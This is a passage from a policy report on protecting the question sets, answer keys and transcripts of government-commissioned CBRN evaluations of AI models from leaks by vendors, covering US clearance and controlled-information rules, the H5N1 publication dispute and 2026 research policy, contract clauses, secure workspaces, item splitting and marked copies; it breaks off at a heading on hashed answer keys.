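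The review's task force has discussed clearer guidance, better marking, recognition of work firms have done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had approved none of these by 30 October 2026. It intends to move to the third revision of SP 800-171, but the National Law Review reports no date for the change.

Until outside assessments resume, a CMMC status at Level 2 may mean only that a company has judged itself compliant. False statements can lead to large penalties, and Mayer Brown notes that false certifications have often led to fraud investigations and settlements. PreVeil acknowledges that firms have inflated their scores. An agency that hands over answer keys would do better to inspect the contractor's systems itself, which is practical with five suppliers but not with 80,000 defence firms.

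### Whether a civilian agency can do the same

NIST can't issue CMMC certificates, but it can write SP 800-171 into its contracts. Civilian agencies have lacked a common rule, but others already set their own requirements. In 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, updated its guide to protecting CUI on contractors' systems, according to JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems*.

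The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a rule on CUI on 23 June 2026, and the comment period closed a month later. The proposal set no timetable for a final version. If adopted, the rule would require civilian contractors that handle CUI to meet the third revision of SP 800-171, report incidents within 72 hours and put the same duties in their subcontracts. It would cover commercial services and exempt only off-the-shelf products. Agencies could also demand an outside assessment, according to the National Law Review.

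For evaluations, the most useful part may be a new form on which the agency lists the CUI in each contract before work starts. Officials would have to decide early whether answer keys, scoring guides and transcripts qualify. A contractor that later found unmarked material that seemed to be CUI would report it within 72 hours and protect it until an official decided. This procedure suits transcripts well because nobody can know their contents in advance.

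The proposal would also require any cloud service that contractors use to handle CUI to meet a federal standard, FedRAMP Moderate, or its equivalent. This would rule out many annotation platforms and free translation websites. Remote desktops would be an attractive alternative because a laptop that receives only a picture of a document held on an approved server is outside the rule. A freelance translator could then work from home without buying a compliant computer, although they could still photograph the screen.

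An earlier draft of the reporting duty covered suspected incidents, but Mayer Brown explains that the current draft covers only actual disclosure, improper alteration or destruction, and unauthorised access to a system. Suppose a vendor discovers that its answer keys have been accessible through a public link for a year and that it has no record of visitors. It can't show that anyone opened them, so it might conclude that it has nothing to report. A contract for CBRN work should require vendors to report such an exposure even without evidence of access.

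Because Scale AI built DualChem under a research agreement, NIST would have to write similar terms into that agreement itself. Universities, where many suitable chemists and biologists work, also have practical concerns. EDUCAUSE Review's *EDUCAUSE Encourages Continued Improvement of FAR CUI Requirements* asks that the version of the standard in force when an agency awards a contract apply until both sides renegotiate. It also asks for assurance that bidders who offer a plan to close their security gaps won't be put at a disadvantage for disclosing them.

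### Foreign experts, native speakers and small firms

The main objection to requiring clearances is that they exclude people a test needs. In the United States only citizens can hold a regular clearance, so the Korean virologist best able to review a Korean answer key may be ineligible, even after years at an American university. A permanent resident isn't a foreign person under export law but still can't get a clearance. Britain has no general bar on foreign nationals, but it usually expects about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so recent arrivals may also be ineligible.

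The American system has an exception, called a Limited Access Authorisation, that allows a non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills to see specified material up to Secret. It doesn't cover Restricted Data or anything the government couldn't release to the person's home country. An authorisation might therefore work for a South Korean biologist on one set of biological questions, but not for a nuclear item. Officials grant them sparingly, and a programme in ten languages couldn't depend on getting one for every reviewer.

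Interim clearances can shorten the wait, but they do not remove the citizenship requirement. DCSA can grant one after early checks, often within weeks, so that the person can start work while the full investigation continues. An interim Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data. The government accepts some extra risk because investigators may find a problem after the person has read the material.

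A small firm can hold a facility clearance without keeping any classified material if its staff work at a government site or in another contractor's cleared offices, which saves the cost of secure rooms and computers. A self-employed specialist can often get a clearance as a consultant to a cleared firm, without a facility clearance of their own. The baker in the sourdough example could write the most sensitive questions in a government room and leave the drafts there.

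Cleared rooms don't help experts who live abroad or whom the rules make ineligible. Requiring clearances for all material would therefore exclude some of a test's best reviewers, as strict export rules can. It seems reasonable to reserve clearances for nuclear weapons design and for the few grade 4 collections whose release would do grave damage. For other grade 3 and grade 4 material, limiting access to a named list of people working on approved computers lets foreign experts take part and still leaves a record of who read what, although export law may exclude some of those experts.

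### What a clearance does not predict

Investigators look mainly at a person's past, but someone who had no debts or grievances at the time of the check may have both three years later. Automated monitoring can catch an arrest or a bankruptcy, but it won't detect a new loyalty or a growing conviction that the public deserves to know something. Cleared people have leaked for both reasons, as the earlier cases show.

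The thirteen guidelines for granting clearances are sensible, but nobody can say with much confidence how much less likely a person who passes them is to leak than one who fails. A direct test would require giving rejected applicants access to secrets and counting how many leaked them, which no government will do. Agencies can study only the people they accepted, and few of those are ever caught leaking.

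A security clearance mostly assesses honesty rather than competence. A loyal employee may still send an answer key to the wrong address, and the clearance process doesn't test whether a translator can recognize a dangerous sentence or whether an engineer will notice that logging has stopped.

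## Dual-use research policy in the life sciences

Biologists have had to manage dangerous knowledge for decades without security clearances, because most of it comes from unclassified work at universities. In 1974, scientists called for a voluntary halt to some early genetic engineering experiments. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, then agreed that the work could continue under strict guidelines. Later American rules focused on dual-use research of concern (DURC). Atanda and colleagues quote the official 2024 definition, which covers life-science research likely to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm.

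Security clearances determine who may read secret material. Policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) also covers whether to do the work at all, how to make it safer and how much of the result to publish. The US government found in 2011 that publication was especially hard to control.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between humans. By autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's team had submitted a paper to *Science* on the virus's airborne spread between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had also submitted similar work to *Nature* by then.

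The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, what the journals should do. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish its paper in full. They could print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had favoured open publication even for papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus.

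Under the plan to publish shortened bird flu papers, people with a legitimate need to know were still supposed to get the full details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Laboratories that track bird flu, for example, might use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain. The journals agreed to consider shortened papers only if those laboratories could see the full versions. The plan therefore depended on a system for sending the missing sections to approved readers, which did not exist.

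Officials spent the next few months trying to create a system for sharing the withheld methods. Export law was a serious obstacle, because the methods would have lost the exemption for published research if they were withheld. As *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* points out, export controls would then have blocked officials from sharing them with health laboratories abroad. The system also needed an agency to run it, but Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

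In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March, when it heard new data and a classified briefing. It also asked about the sharing system, and officials said they had not yet found one.

This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought someone who meant harm could use Fouchier's paper immediately,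 and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit much from it. *Nature* published on 2 May and *Science* in June.

It is unclear how much the lack of a controlled-access system caused the reversal, because the papers had also changed. The board's written findings rest mostly on the science. But Berns said the board had been unable to make redaction work, and CTV News reported that another member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice if that had been feasible. The board still urged the government to develop a controlled-access system quickly. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the outcome, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

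### What the failure means for vendors

A government that commissions an AI evaluation can restrict access to hazardous material more easily than the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers could. It shares the material with a few dozen people under contract rather than an unknown number of laboratories around the world, and no journal is waiting to publish the answers. The H5N1 case is therefore poor evidence that restricted sharing can't work, but much better evidence that officials can't set it up in a hurry once the dangerous text exists.

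Suppose the forty answers on fermentation prove more hazardous than anyone expected, and the contractor wants to send its Polish translator a redacted version. Somebody has to decide what to redact, approve the translator, settle the export question and provide a secure system. If nobody has done this in advance, the contractor will be under deadline pressure to send the whole file, much as the board ended up recommending publication of the methods.

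The board later proposed four tests for deciding when to restrict a flu paper. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists them:

- The research creates a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little extra information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

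An agency could adapt these to decide whether a vendor gets the full scoring guide. The fourth is close to uplift, though it considers only how easily someone could use the information, not what they could already find elsewhere. The board did not require a paper to meet all four, and it called such assessments "informed but subjective judgments". Eighteen experts split 12 to 6 over one manuscript, so an agency should expect its own reviewers to disagree about an answer key and should decide beforehand who has the final word.

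### From the 2012 policy to the one of July 2026

The first government-wide DURC policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. It required federal agencies to look for seven types of experiment with fifteen named agents and toxins. A second policy in 2014 made universities and other institutions responsible for finding and reviewing such work. In 2017 the government added a separate review, by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous.

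In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a single policy that combined these schemes and covered many more agents. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published a notice in January 2025 on how it would apply the policy (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). But on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH withdrew its notice. Research institutions had already developed procedures for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory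 Biosafety* (2025).

The replacement took more than ten months longer than the order allowed. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all the earlier policies and gives up their lists of agents. It bans federal funding for research with any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Those outcomes are:

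- more harmful effects
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in which hosts or tissues the agent infects
- a more susceptible host population
- the revival of an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes can get federal money only after an independent panel has reviewed it. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or by listed people and institutions anywhere outside the United States.

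Much of this procedure may not be running yet. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, but by early December there had apparently been no public announcement that either was in place. Under NIH's late-July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency has already flagged stay on hold until its own requirements are ready. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

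### A review, step by step

If baker's yeast were a dangerous agent, a university laboratory hoping to breed a strain that stays active in a cold kitchen would be seeking greater stability, which is one of the seven outcomes.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first judgement. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must state in writing whether the work meets either definition and consider risks from information as well as from the organism. Work counts as having the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Under the 2014 policy, the investigator would first have checked whether yeast was among the fifteen listed agents and toxins.

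If the policy may cover the research, the investigator and a university committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The institution's designated contact for this kind of research certifies the application, and the institution faces legal penalties if the application is untruthful. The funding agency then does its own check of the investigator's statement.

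If the agency is considering the project for funding, the investigator and committee must also produce a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan describes changes to the experiment that will prevent a prohibited result. The yeast laboratory might use a strain that cannot live outside the laboratory's flasks. The plan also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and materials, controls on passing technology to others, and warning a journal's publisher before submitting a manuscript. The independent panel reviews all this and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible, but the funding agency makes the decision.

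The university committee checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan. If the risk grows, the investigator must stop work and report the increase. If the work may have crossed into prohibited research, the investigator must tell the committee, the named official and the agency within 24 hours. An institution or investigator that fails to recognise and report such work can lose funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

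The procedure is weakest where the H5N1 board struggled. An agency can make funding conditional on steps to protect information, but the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts about potentially dangerous work. Fourteen years ago the board called for a system for sending withheld methods to approved readers, but the policy does not create one, so a laboratory with the same problem would have to improvise again.

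### Three kinds of evaluation material

The policy applies to research with a biological agent, so it does not cover most of what an AI evaluation produces. It excludes chemical and nuclear tests, except those on toxins from living things. Whether a biological test is covered depends on whether anyone works with an organism.

| Material | Is independent review required before funding? | What might still apply |
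|---|---|---|
| A written question set with its answer key | No | The ban on funding life-science research that involves listed foreign people or institutions, if writing questions counts as research |
| A laboratory uplift study run by a contractor | Only if the experiment could lead to one of the seven outcomes | The investigator's written statement and the contract terms |
| Transcripts of a model's answers | No | Review of any later proposal to carry out what a transcript describes |

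The policy does not cover the question set because writing about an organism does not alter it. But if an expert checked an answer by running the experiment, the policy would cover the experiment.

The uplift study is closer to ordinary research. The policy counts companies and sole traders that do life-science research as research institutions, so a firm such as Signature Science or Battelle could qualify if it ran such a study. But a well-designed study avoids dangerous organisms. The tasks in the novice trial described earlier, for example, only modelled the making of a virus. The investigator would probably declare that such a study meets neither definition, so the panel would never see it. The study's most sensitive products may be the transcripts and the record of where novices got stuck, and the policy has no separate procedure for either.

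The policy covers transcripts least well. A transcript that leads a beginner through several hard steps belongs in grade 4 on the scale used earlier, yet the policy classes its production as computational work at most. The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign person or institution. It does apply once a researcher proposes to make the organism that the software designed. The policy therefore separates design from construction, while a CBRN evaluation deals almost entirely with information that comes before construction.

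The previous administration's policy might have reached a little further. A National Academies account of a 2025 workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing computational studies noted that such research "may fall under" that policy's categories. On AI, the new policy only commits the White House science office to bringing agencies together to monitor the overlap with biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this light treatment with the administration's own AI Action Plan, which warned that malicious people could use AI to help make pathogens. The light treatment is defensible, since a rule against computational design would cover much vaccine and drug research, but it leaves the information hazard to other rules.

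### Whether the duties reach subcontractors

The policy applies to federally funded life-science research, but it does not clearly cover subcontractors. Agencies must put compliance terms into every life-science research contract, grant and similar agreement by 16 January 2027. The other party must confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to pursue a false statement as fraud. The policy does not mention subcontractors, and it defines an award as money from a federal agency, whereas a laboratory hired by a contractor is paid by the contractor.

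Some duties apply to such a laboratory indirectly, through the lead investigator, who must make sure that partner organisations' staff have proper training and oversight. The lead investigator must also give the agency the names and employers of everyone who contributes substantially to the science, paid or unpaid. That list would include the subcontractor's senior biologist but probably not a translator or a cloud engineer. Unless the agencies' guidance is clearer, an official who wants the duties to bind a subcontractor should write them into the contract.

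Scale AI's DualChem benchmark seems to fall outside the policy, both because it concerns chemistry and because the agency could not pay the company for it. The British and European evaluation contracts also fall outside it, since other governments fund them. But an American institution that also receives federal life-science funds would have to report any potentially dangerous research on organisms it did for a foreign client.

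### Do agent lists miss new risks?

Critics of the older policies argued that a fixed list can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Atanda and colleagues found those policies too closely tied to a set of regulated pathogens to guide work on AI in biology or on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They also report that the biosecurity board concluded in 2023 that the rules covered only a small fraction of relevant research. Like the export control list, a list of agents would miss transcripts whose danger lies in general laboratory technique.

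Defenders of lists can reply that a list lets everyone know which rules apply to them, and the response to the 2026 policy gives them some support. The government's web page, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), promises "a single, clear standard", but scientists who have to apply it disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that it will discourage infectious disease research in general.

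Huxiu also reports that about half of the 40 projects NIH paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH paused them before the new policy, but it used a similarly broad definition without a list, and it included work that few people would consider a pandemic risk. For evaluations, combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. A short list of subjects could trigger review automatically, and for everything else a reviewer could consider whether the material would help a beginner get past a hard step.

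### Can institutions review themselves?

Every version of the policy since 2014 has left the first judgement to people who want the project to go ahead. The researcher wants the grant, and the university receives part of it. Federal review has not clearly made up for this. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of such research, notes that the HHS panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. That record is not reassuring, because the board's finding about missed research suggests that funders often failed to refer dangerous proposals. Outsiders have had difficulty judging these reviews, and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), from Congress's audit office, called on HHS to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risk.

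The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for moving final approval from NIH to an independent commission. The usual reply is that the person who designed an experiment knows best what it might produce, and that no national panel could read every proposal. Both points are sound, and the 2026 policy is meant to accommodate them. Researchers and universities still do the first screening, but the new panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless each year. Even at that maximum rate, a random audit would miss a single false statement three times out of four. The panel can also only make recommendations, and the agencies that fund the research set it up and keep the final decision.

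An evaluation contractor that grades its own material has a similar conflict of interest. So does the commissioning agency, which wants the test finished before the next model comes out. A scientist from another agency, with no stake in the deadline, would be a better judge of the most sensitive sets.

### What an evaluation programme can borrow

Although the American policy covers little evaluation material, an agency can copy its procedure by contract. The most valuable part is review before the work starts. When the flu board saw the H5N1 papers, the experiments were over and journals had the manuscripts, so it could only argue about publication. A reviewer who sees a specification for forty fermentation questions can still remove the five most hazardous, or have someone write them on a government computer. The review has to be quick, because the federal panel's 90 days would be longer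 than a contract as short as FutureHouse's. One expert could probably read a specification for forty questions in a day or two.

The mitigation plan could be equally short. For the bread test, it might require that answer keys stay on government machines, that each translator see four questions, and that red-teamers stop and report if a model produces a complete method for rescuing a loaf. It should also specify who may approve a new reader, a decision nobody was ready to make in 2012. The reviewer should look at the plan again after the first few sessions, once there are transcripts to judge.

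One named person should be responsible for the plan across all the firms involved, with the authority to halt work and a duty to report problems within 24 hours. The federal policy requires a named official at each institution, but an evaluation may pass through six or more organisations, and a fault can go unnoticed if each assumes another is checking. The person needs an up-to-date list of who holds which files and enough technical knowledge to understand why a given file is dangerous.

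## Contract terms and technical limits on what a vendor can see

One person can halt work at six organisations only if all six have agreed to it by contract. The body that commissions an evaluation can write such a contract without waiting for a new law. It can also build systems that show each vendor only part of the material. These technical limits restrain even people who would break a contract, which contract terms mostly fail to do, but the limits usually cost more and can make the evaluation worse.

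### What the EU and UK documents require

The security terms of the main CBRN evaluation contracts are mostly not public. The Commission's and DSIT's tender notices leave these terms to other documents, so the terms may still be strict. The signed contracts do not appear to be public either.

Contracts for other work give some idea of the standard terms. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, drafted a *Service Contract* in 2025 for hiring an insurance broker, and the AI Office's contract may have similar general conditions. In Britain, DSIT used an *Order Form* (2025) to hire RAND Europe to study AI risks in critical infrastructure for AISI. DSIT placed that order through RM6200, a purchasing framework it had also used for Deloitte's £400,000 chemistry and biology benchmarks, so the two contracts may share many terms.

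The RAND order includes a security schedule, but the published copy shows only the name of the attached file. DSIT also blacked out the figure it uses to calculate the supplier's maximum liability. One useful term that remains visible requires RAND to prepare each deliverable in a redacted version for publication and a full version for the government. The two sides agree on the redactions when they review near-final drafts, which would be late for a CBRN report that several vendors had already read.

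Other public buyers publish more about their security requirements. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, tells bidders that they will hold OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material and need Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, requires a local security officer and personal clearances for one lot of a tender. This detail would hardly help a thief, and a small virology firm could use it to estimate its security costs before bidding.

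### Passing duties down to the translator

A flow-down clause obliges a contractor to impose its own duties on its subcontractors, to prevent careless handling by vendors that have no contract with the government. The European External Action Service's terms require the contractor to pass on its conflict-of-interest duties in writing, obtain a confidentiality commitment from everyone else involved and prove on request that it has done so. In the Commission's CBRN consortium, similar terms would bind the three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp.

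The clause costs little more than lawyers' time, but if one firm forgets to pass it on, the subcontractors below that firm aren't bound by it. Large software companies also seldom accept a small customer's terms. The government usually can't sue a translator it has no contract with, so everyone who reads an answer key should sign a one-page agreement directly with the commissioning body.

The confidentiality duty in the same EU terms covers only information that one of the parties has identified in writing as confidential, and a transcript has no such marking when a model produces it. A CBRN contract should therefore declare all items, answer keys, scoring guides and transcripts confidential from the moment they exist. The EU terms also require contractors to protect a client's secrets as well as they protect their own, and in any case with due diligence. The first requirement offers little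 protection if a firm is careless with its own secrets.

Requiring approval for subcontractors lets officials refuse a vendor with poor security or clients that raise concerns. The EU terms require written permission for any subcontractor not named in the contractor's bid. Each request may take a few days. The main weakness is that officials approve firms rather than people, and a cloud host or annotation platform may not count as a subcontractor. DSIT's order with RAND lists no key subcontractors, yet it requires independent quality checks on every deliverable and suggests that an outside academic could do them. In a CBRN test, that academic would also see the answer keys. The approval list should therefore include everyone who can open the files and every program that processes them.

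A ban on outside AI and translation tools would address leaks like Statoil's. Neither the EU terms nor the published part of the RAND order explicitly bans them, although the EU rule against disclosing confidential information to third parties arguably covers pasting a marked item into a public translation website. A ban is hard to enforce on a freelancer's own laptop, but people are more likely to obey it if the government pays for a decent offline tool for them to use.

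One standard EU term would hinder an emergency stop, because it requires the contractor to tell its staff that they may not take direct instructions from the contracting authority. An official who saw a red-teaming session going wrong would have to call the contractor's manager and wait. Officials can demand that the contractor replace a worker who lacks expertise or disrupts their premises, but the clause doesn't mention security concerns. The contract's special conditions override its general ones, so adding a sentence or two to the special conditions could fix both problems.

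### Conflicts of interest

The EU terms require contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, report any in writing as soon as possible and correct them immediately. For CBRN tests, the most common conflict is probably that evaluators also work for the companies whose models they test. SecureBio, for example, licenses evaluations to AI developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Government test items could reach developers in the same way.

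A useful clause would require each vendor to list its developer clients and to keep the government's item writers off related work for those clients, as suggested earlier for Mercor's experts. The clause would rely on vendors to report their own conflicts. Standards in this area are still developing. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts how independent outside evaluators should be, particularly those that developers hire.

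### Logging, audit and incident deadlines

A log records who opened which item and when. Staff can use it to spot someone reading outside their assignment and, after a leak, to narrow the list of suspects. Logs are cheap to store but take staff time to read, and if nobody reads them routinely, they help only in investigating a leak. A vendor's administrator might alter a log on the vendor's own server, so each entry should go to the government as soon as it is recorded.

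Audit clauses let officials check whether a vendor is doing what it promised. Under the EU terms, they can inspect premises and records at any time during the contract and for five years after the final payment. This procedure is better suited to checking accounts than investigating leaks, because it begins with a letter, gives the contractor 30 days to comment on a provisional report, and can take up to 60 more days to produce a final one. The visible terms of DSIT's order allow security audits only for personal data. The government pays for these audits, which can extend to the premises of third parties that RAND appoints. A quicker test would be to pick one item at random and ask the vendor to list, by the end of the day, everyone who has opened it, since being unable to do so would reveal a problem even if the vendor holds security certificates.

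Both contracts set a 48-hour deadline for reporting a breach of personal data, such as the loss of a list of the vendor's annotators. The British one also covers circumstances likely to lead to a breach, so it would probably apply to a public link that nobody is known to have opened. Neither published text sets a similar deadline for other confidential material, although DSIT's unseen security schedule may. A vendor that lost its annotators' answer keys might therefore have no fixed deadline for reporting the loss.

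For CBRN material, it seems reasonable to require vendors to report a leak within 24 hours of first suspecting it, though a deadline won't help with leaks they never notice. Officials will get some false alarms, and they should promise not to punish a vendor merely for reporting one, or vendors will wait until they are sure.

### Deletion

A deletion clause requires the vendor to return the material and erase its copies when the work ends, which limits how long those copies can leak. The direct cost is small, but the vendor loses the questions it would need for next year's test unless the government keeps a set and lends it back.

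Standard EU terms require the contractor to keep all original documents for five years after the final payment, which conflicts with deleting evaluation material sooner. Auditors need invoices and timesheets for that long, but not answer keys. The special conditions could require the contractor to hand all evaluation material to the Commission and keep only its financial records. DSIT's order limits RAND's exit plan to two A4 pages, which is sensible for a study of infrastructure but probably too short to list every place an answer key has been.

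Deletion is also hard to verify. A signed certificate shows that someone believes the files are gone, but copies in translation memories, email attachments and backups are easy to forget. The government can avoid most of this problem by keeping the files off vendors' computers.

### Liability and a small vendor's means

Under the EU terms, a contractor is liable for losses up to three times the contract price, including losses its subcontractors cause. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Each member of a joint bid is liable for the whole amount. If the AI Office used the same terms for its CBRN lot, which SamuelK valued at €1.8 million, the cap would be €5.4 million.

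A payment of €5.4 million would easily cover a new test, since the WMDP benchmark cost a little over $200,000. But it would be a tiny fraction of the damage from a successful attack, and the government would struggle to prove that a leaked answer key had contributed to one. The government may also be unable to collect the €5.4 million. Even if liability is unlimited, it can recover no more than the contractor's assets and insurance will cover. A non-profit institute or small consultancy may have only enough cash for a few months' costs, and a freelance translator has less. AISI's £2.3 million evaluation fund went to a small or medium-sized firm.

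Raising the cap would therefore do little to make small vendors more careful, and it could drive away the specialists a test needs. Money the government has not yet paid is a better incentive. The EU terms allow a performance guarantee of up to 10% of the price, or €180,000 for the CBRN lot, but officials must release it once they approve the work, and the contractor may still hold files at that point. The contract could instead make the last payment depend on an inspection of the contractor's systems after it deletes the files.

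### Workspaces without download and secure rooms

A government-hosted workspace is a remote desktop with the files on a government server. The government can block downloading, printing and copying text to other programs. This protects against careless sharing, bulk copying and theft from a vendor's computers, and leaves little to delete afterwards. A worker can still photograph the screen or remember a sentence.

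Workers also need reference material. If they leave the workspace to search the web, their search terms can give the search company a fair idea of the question they are working on. The workspace should therefore include an offline library and translation software, and someone has to keep them up to date.

If the government hosts the files, it takes on new costs and vendors. AISI already pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems, under DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*. DSIT also gave Avella Security a short-term contract to provide the institute with specialist security support (DSIT, 2026). A central workspace concentrates the risk, as a shared translation platform does, but the government can inspect one system of its own more thoroughly than ten vendors' systems.

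A secure room also makes photography harder. Workers leave their phones outside and read on a computer with no internet connection. Charnock and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other industries, including on-site document rooms, escorts for visitors and bans on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. The room need not be expensive, but experts have to travel to it, and for a test in ten languages some would have to cross a continent to review a few dozen items. A secure room therefore makes most sense for grade 4 collections.

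### Stand-ins, separate keys and internal scoring

Much of the work on a test does not require the real items. Harmless questions in the same format are enough for annotators to learn the scoring system, engineers to debug the test program, and translation agencies to quote a price. If the real test were about sourdough, the practice questions could be about cake. Scale AI's public links would have exposed much less if its manuals had contained only harmless examples. An expert can write 20 or 30 of these questions in a few days.

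Harmless stand-in questions don't reproduce every problem. A model will answer a question about baking a cake but may refuse a dangerous one, or a filter may cut off its answer halfway. A program tested only on harmless questions may record a refusal as a wrong answer or crash on an empty reply, and someone will then have to open the real transcripts to find out why. Engineers can avoid most of these problems by including a few invented refusals and broken replies in the practice material.

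The real questions and answer keys can be kept in separate databases, linked only by random item numbers, so that people who take the test to provide a human baseline see the questions but not the keys. A thief would need both databases to get the full set. Separating them takes some engineering time, and one numbering error could cause every answer to be graded against the wrong key. The protection is also limited, because whoever writes an item has to know both the question and the answer, a multiple-choice question lists the correct answer among its options, and a good enough expert can reconstruct a missing key.

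The government can automate scoring inside the secure system by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Only the scores leave the system, so no outside grading service receives the questions, answer keys and transcripts together. This requires expensive hardware, and the model may be a weaker grader than the best commercial one. Experts can do the necessary hand checks in the same workspace.

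### Two hundred items and twenty workers

Suppose a government commissions a test of 200 questions about sourdough, with answer keys and scoring guides, and the contractor hires 20 bakers to write and check them. If every baker can open everything, any one of them can leak the whole test. Limiting each baker to the ten questions they write reduces what one person can leak to 5% of the test.

If each baker independently has a 1% chance of leaking, splitting the items reduces the average loss from about 36 items to two. The chance that at least one baker leaks stays at about 18%, by the handler-count formula used earlier for translation.

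Checking the items brings some of the risk back. A baker who has written a wrong answer key is unlikely to notice, so somebody else should read each item, and then every baker sees more of the test:

| Arrangement | Items one worker could leak | Pairs of items that at least one worker can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 200 (100%) | 19,900 (100%) |
| Split, author only | 10 (5%) | 900 (4.5%) |
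| Split, author and one checker | 20 (10%) | At most 3,800 (19%) |
| Split, author and two checkers | 30 (15%) | At most 8,700 (44%) |

The last column matters because people can spot some faults only by seeing two items together. Two bakers might write nearly the same question, or one answer key might recommend letting dough rise at 24°C and another at 28°C. If only its writer sees each item, the chance that anyone can spot a given clash is 4.5%. Even with two checkers per item, it is below half.

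Software in the secure system can compare all 19,900 pairs of test items for similar wording, though it will catch duplicates more reliably than contradictions. Alternatively, one editor could read all 200 items. If each person with full access has a 1% chance of leaking the test, the editor adds a 1% risk of losing all of it, compared with about 18% when 20 people have full access. That added risk seems acceptable for a coherent test, provided the government chooses the editor and the editor works in a secure room.

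Splitting also makes scoring less consistent, since 20 bakers may disagree about what deserves half a point. Having them all mark the same few cake answers first would show who is strict and who is generous.

The contractor should divide the items so that no question writer gets a complete run of steps from one method, because ten consecutive steps are worth more to a thief than ten scattered questions. This is hard to arrange because the best person to write questions about a method is a specialist in that method, who would normally write all of them. Two writers who are friends can also pool their shares, and dividing the items does not protect against an intruder who copies the platform's whole database.

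### Marked copies

A marked copy differs slightly from everyone else's, so a leaked text can be traced to the person who had it. For example, one baker's version might have "dense and gummy" where another's has "gummy and dense". Five such choices with two options each give 32 versions, enough for 20 workers. Software can produce these versions cheaply, but an expert should confirm that no change alters the answer.

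The marks are meant to deter deliberate leaks and help investigators afterwards, but they can't block a leak. A leaker can remove most of them by paraphrasing or translating the text, and two workers can find them by comparing copies. The marks also help only if somebody finds the leaked text, which is least likely for the most dangerous leaks. Even a clear match only identifies the copy, which a hacker may have stolen from an innocent worker. If the items are split so that only two or three people see each one, the access log already gives a short list of suspects and the marks add little.

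### Hashed answer keys

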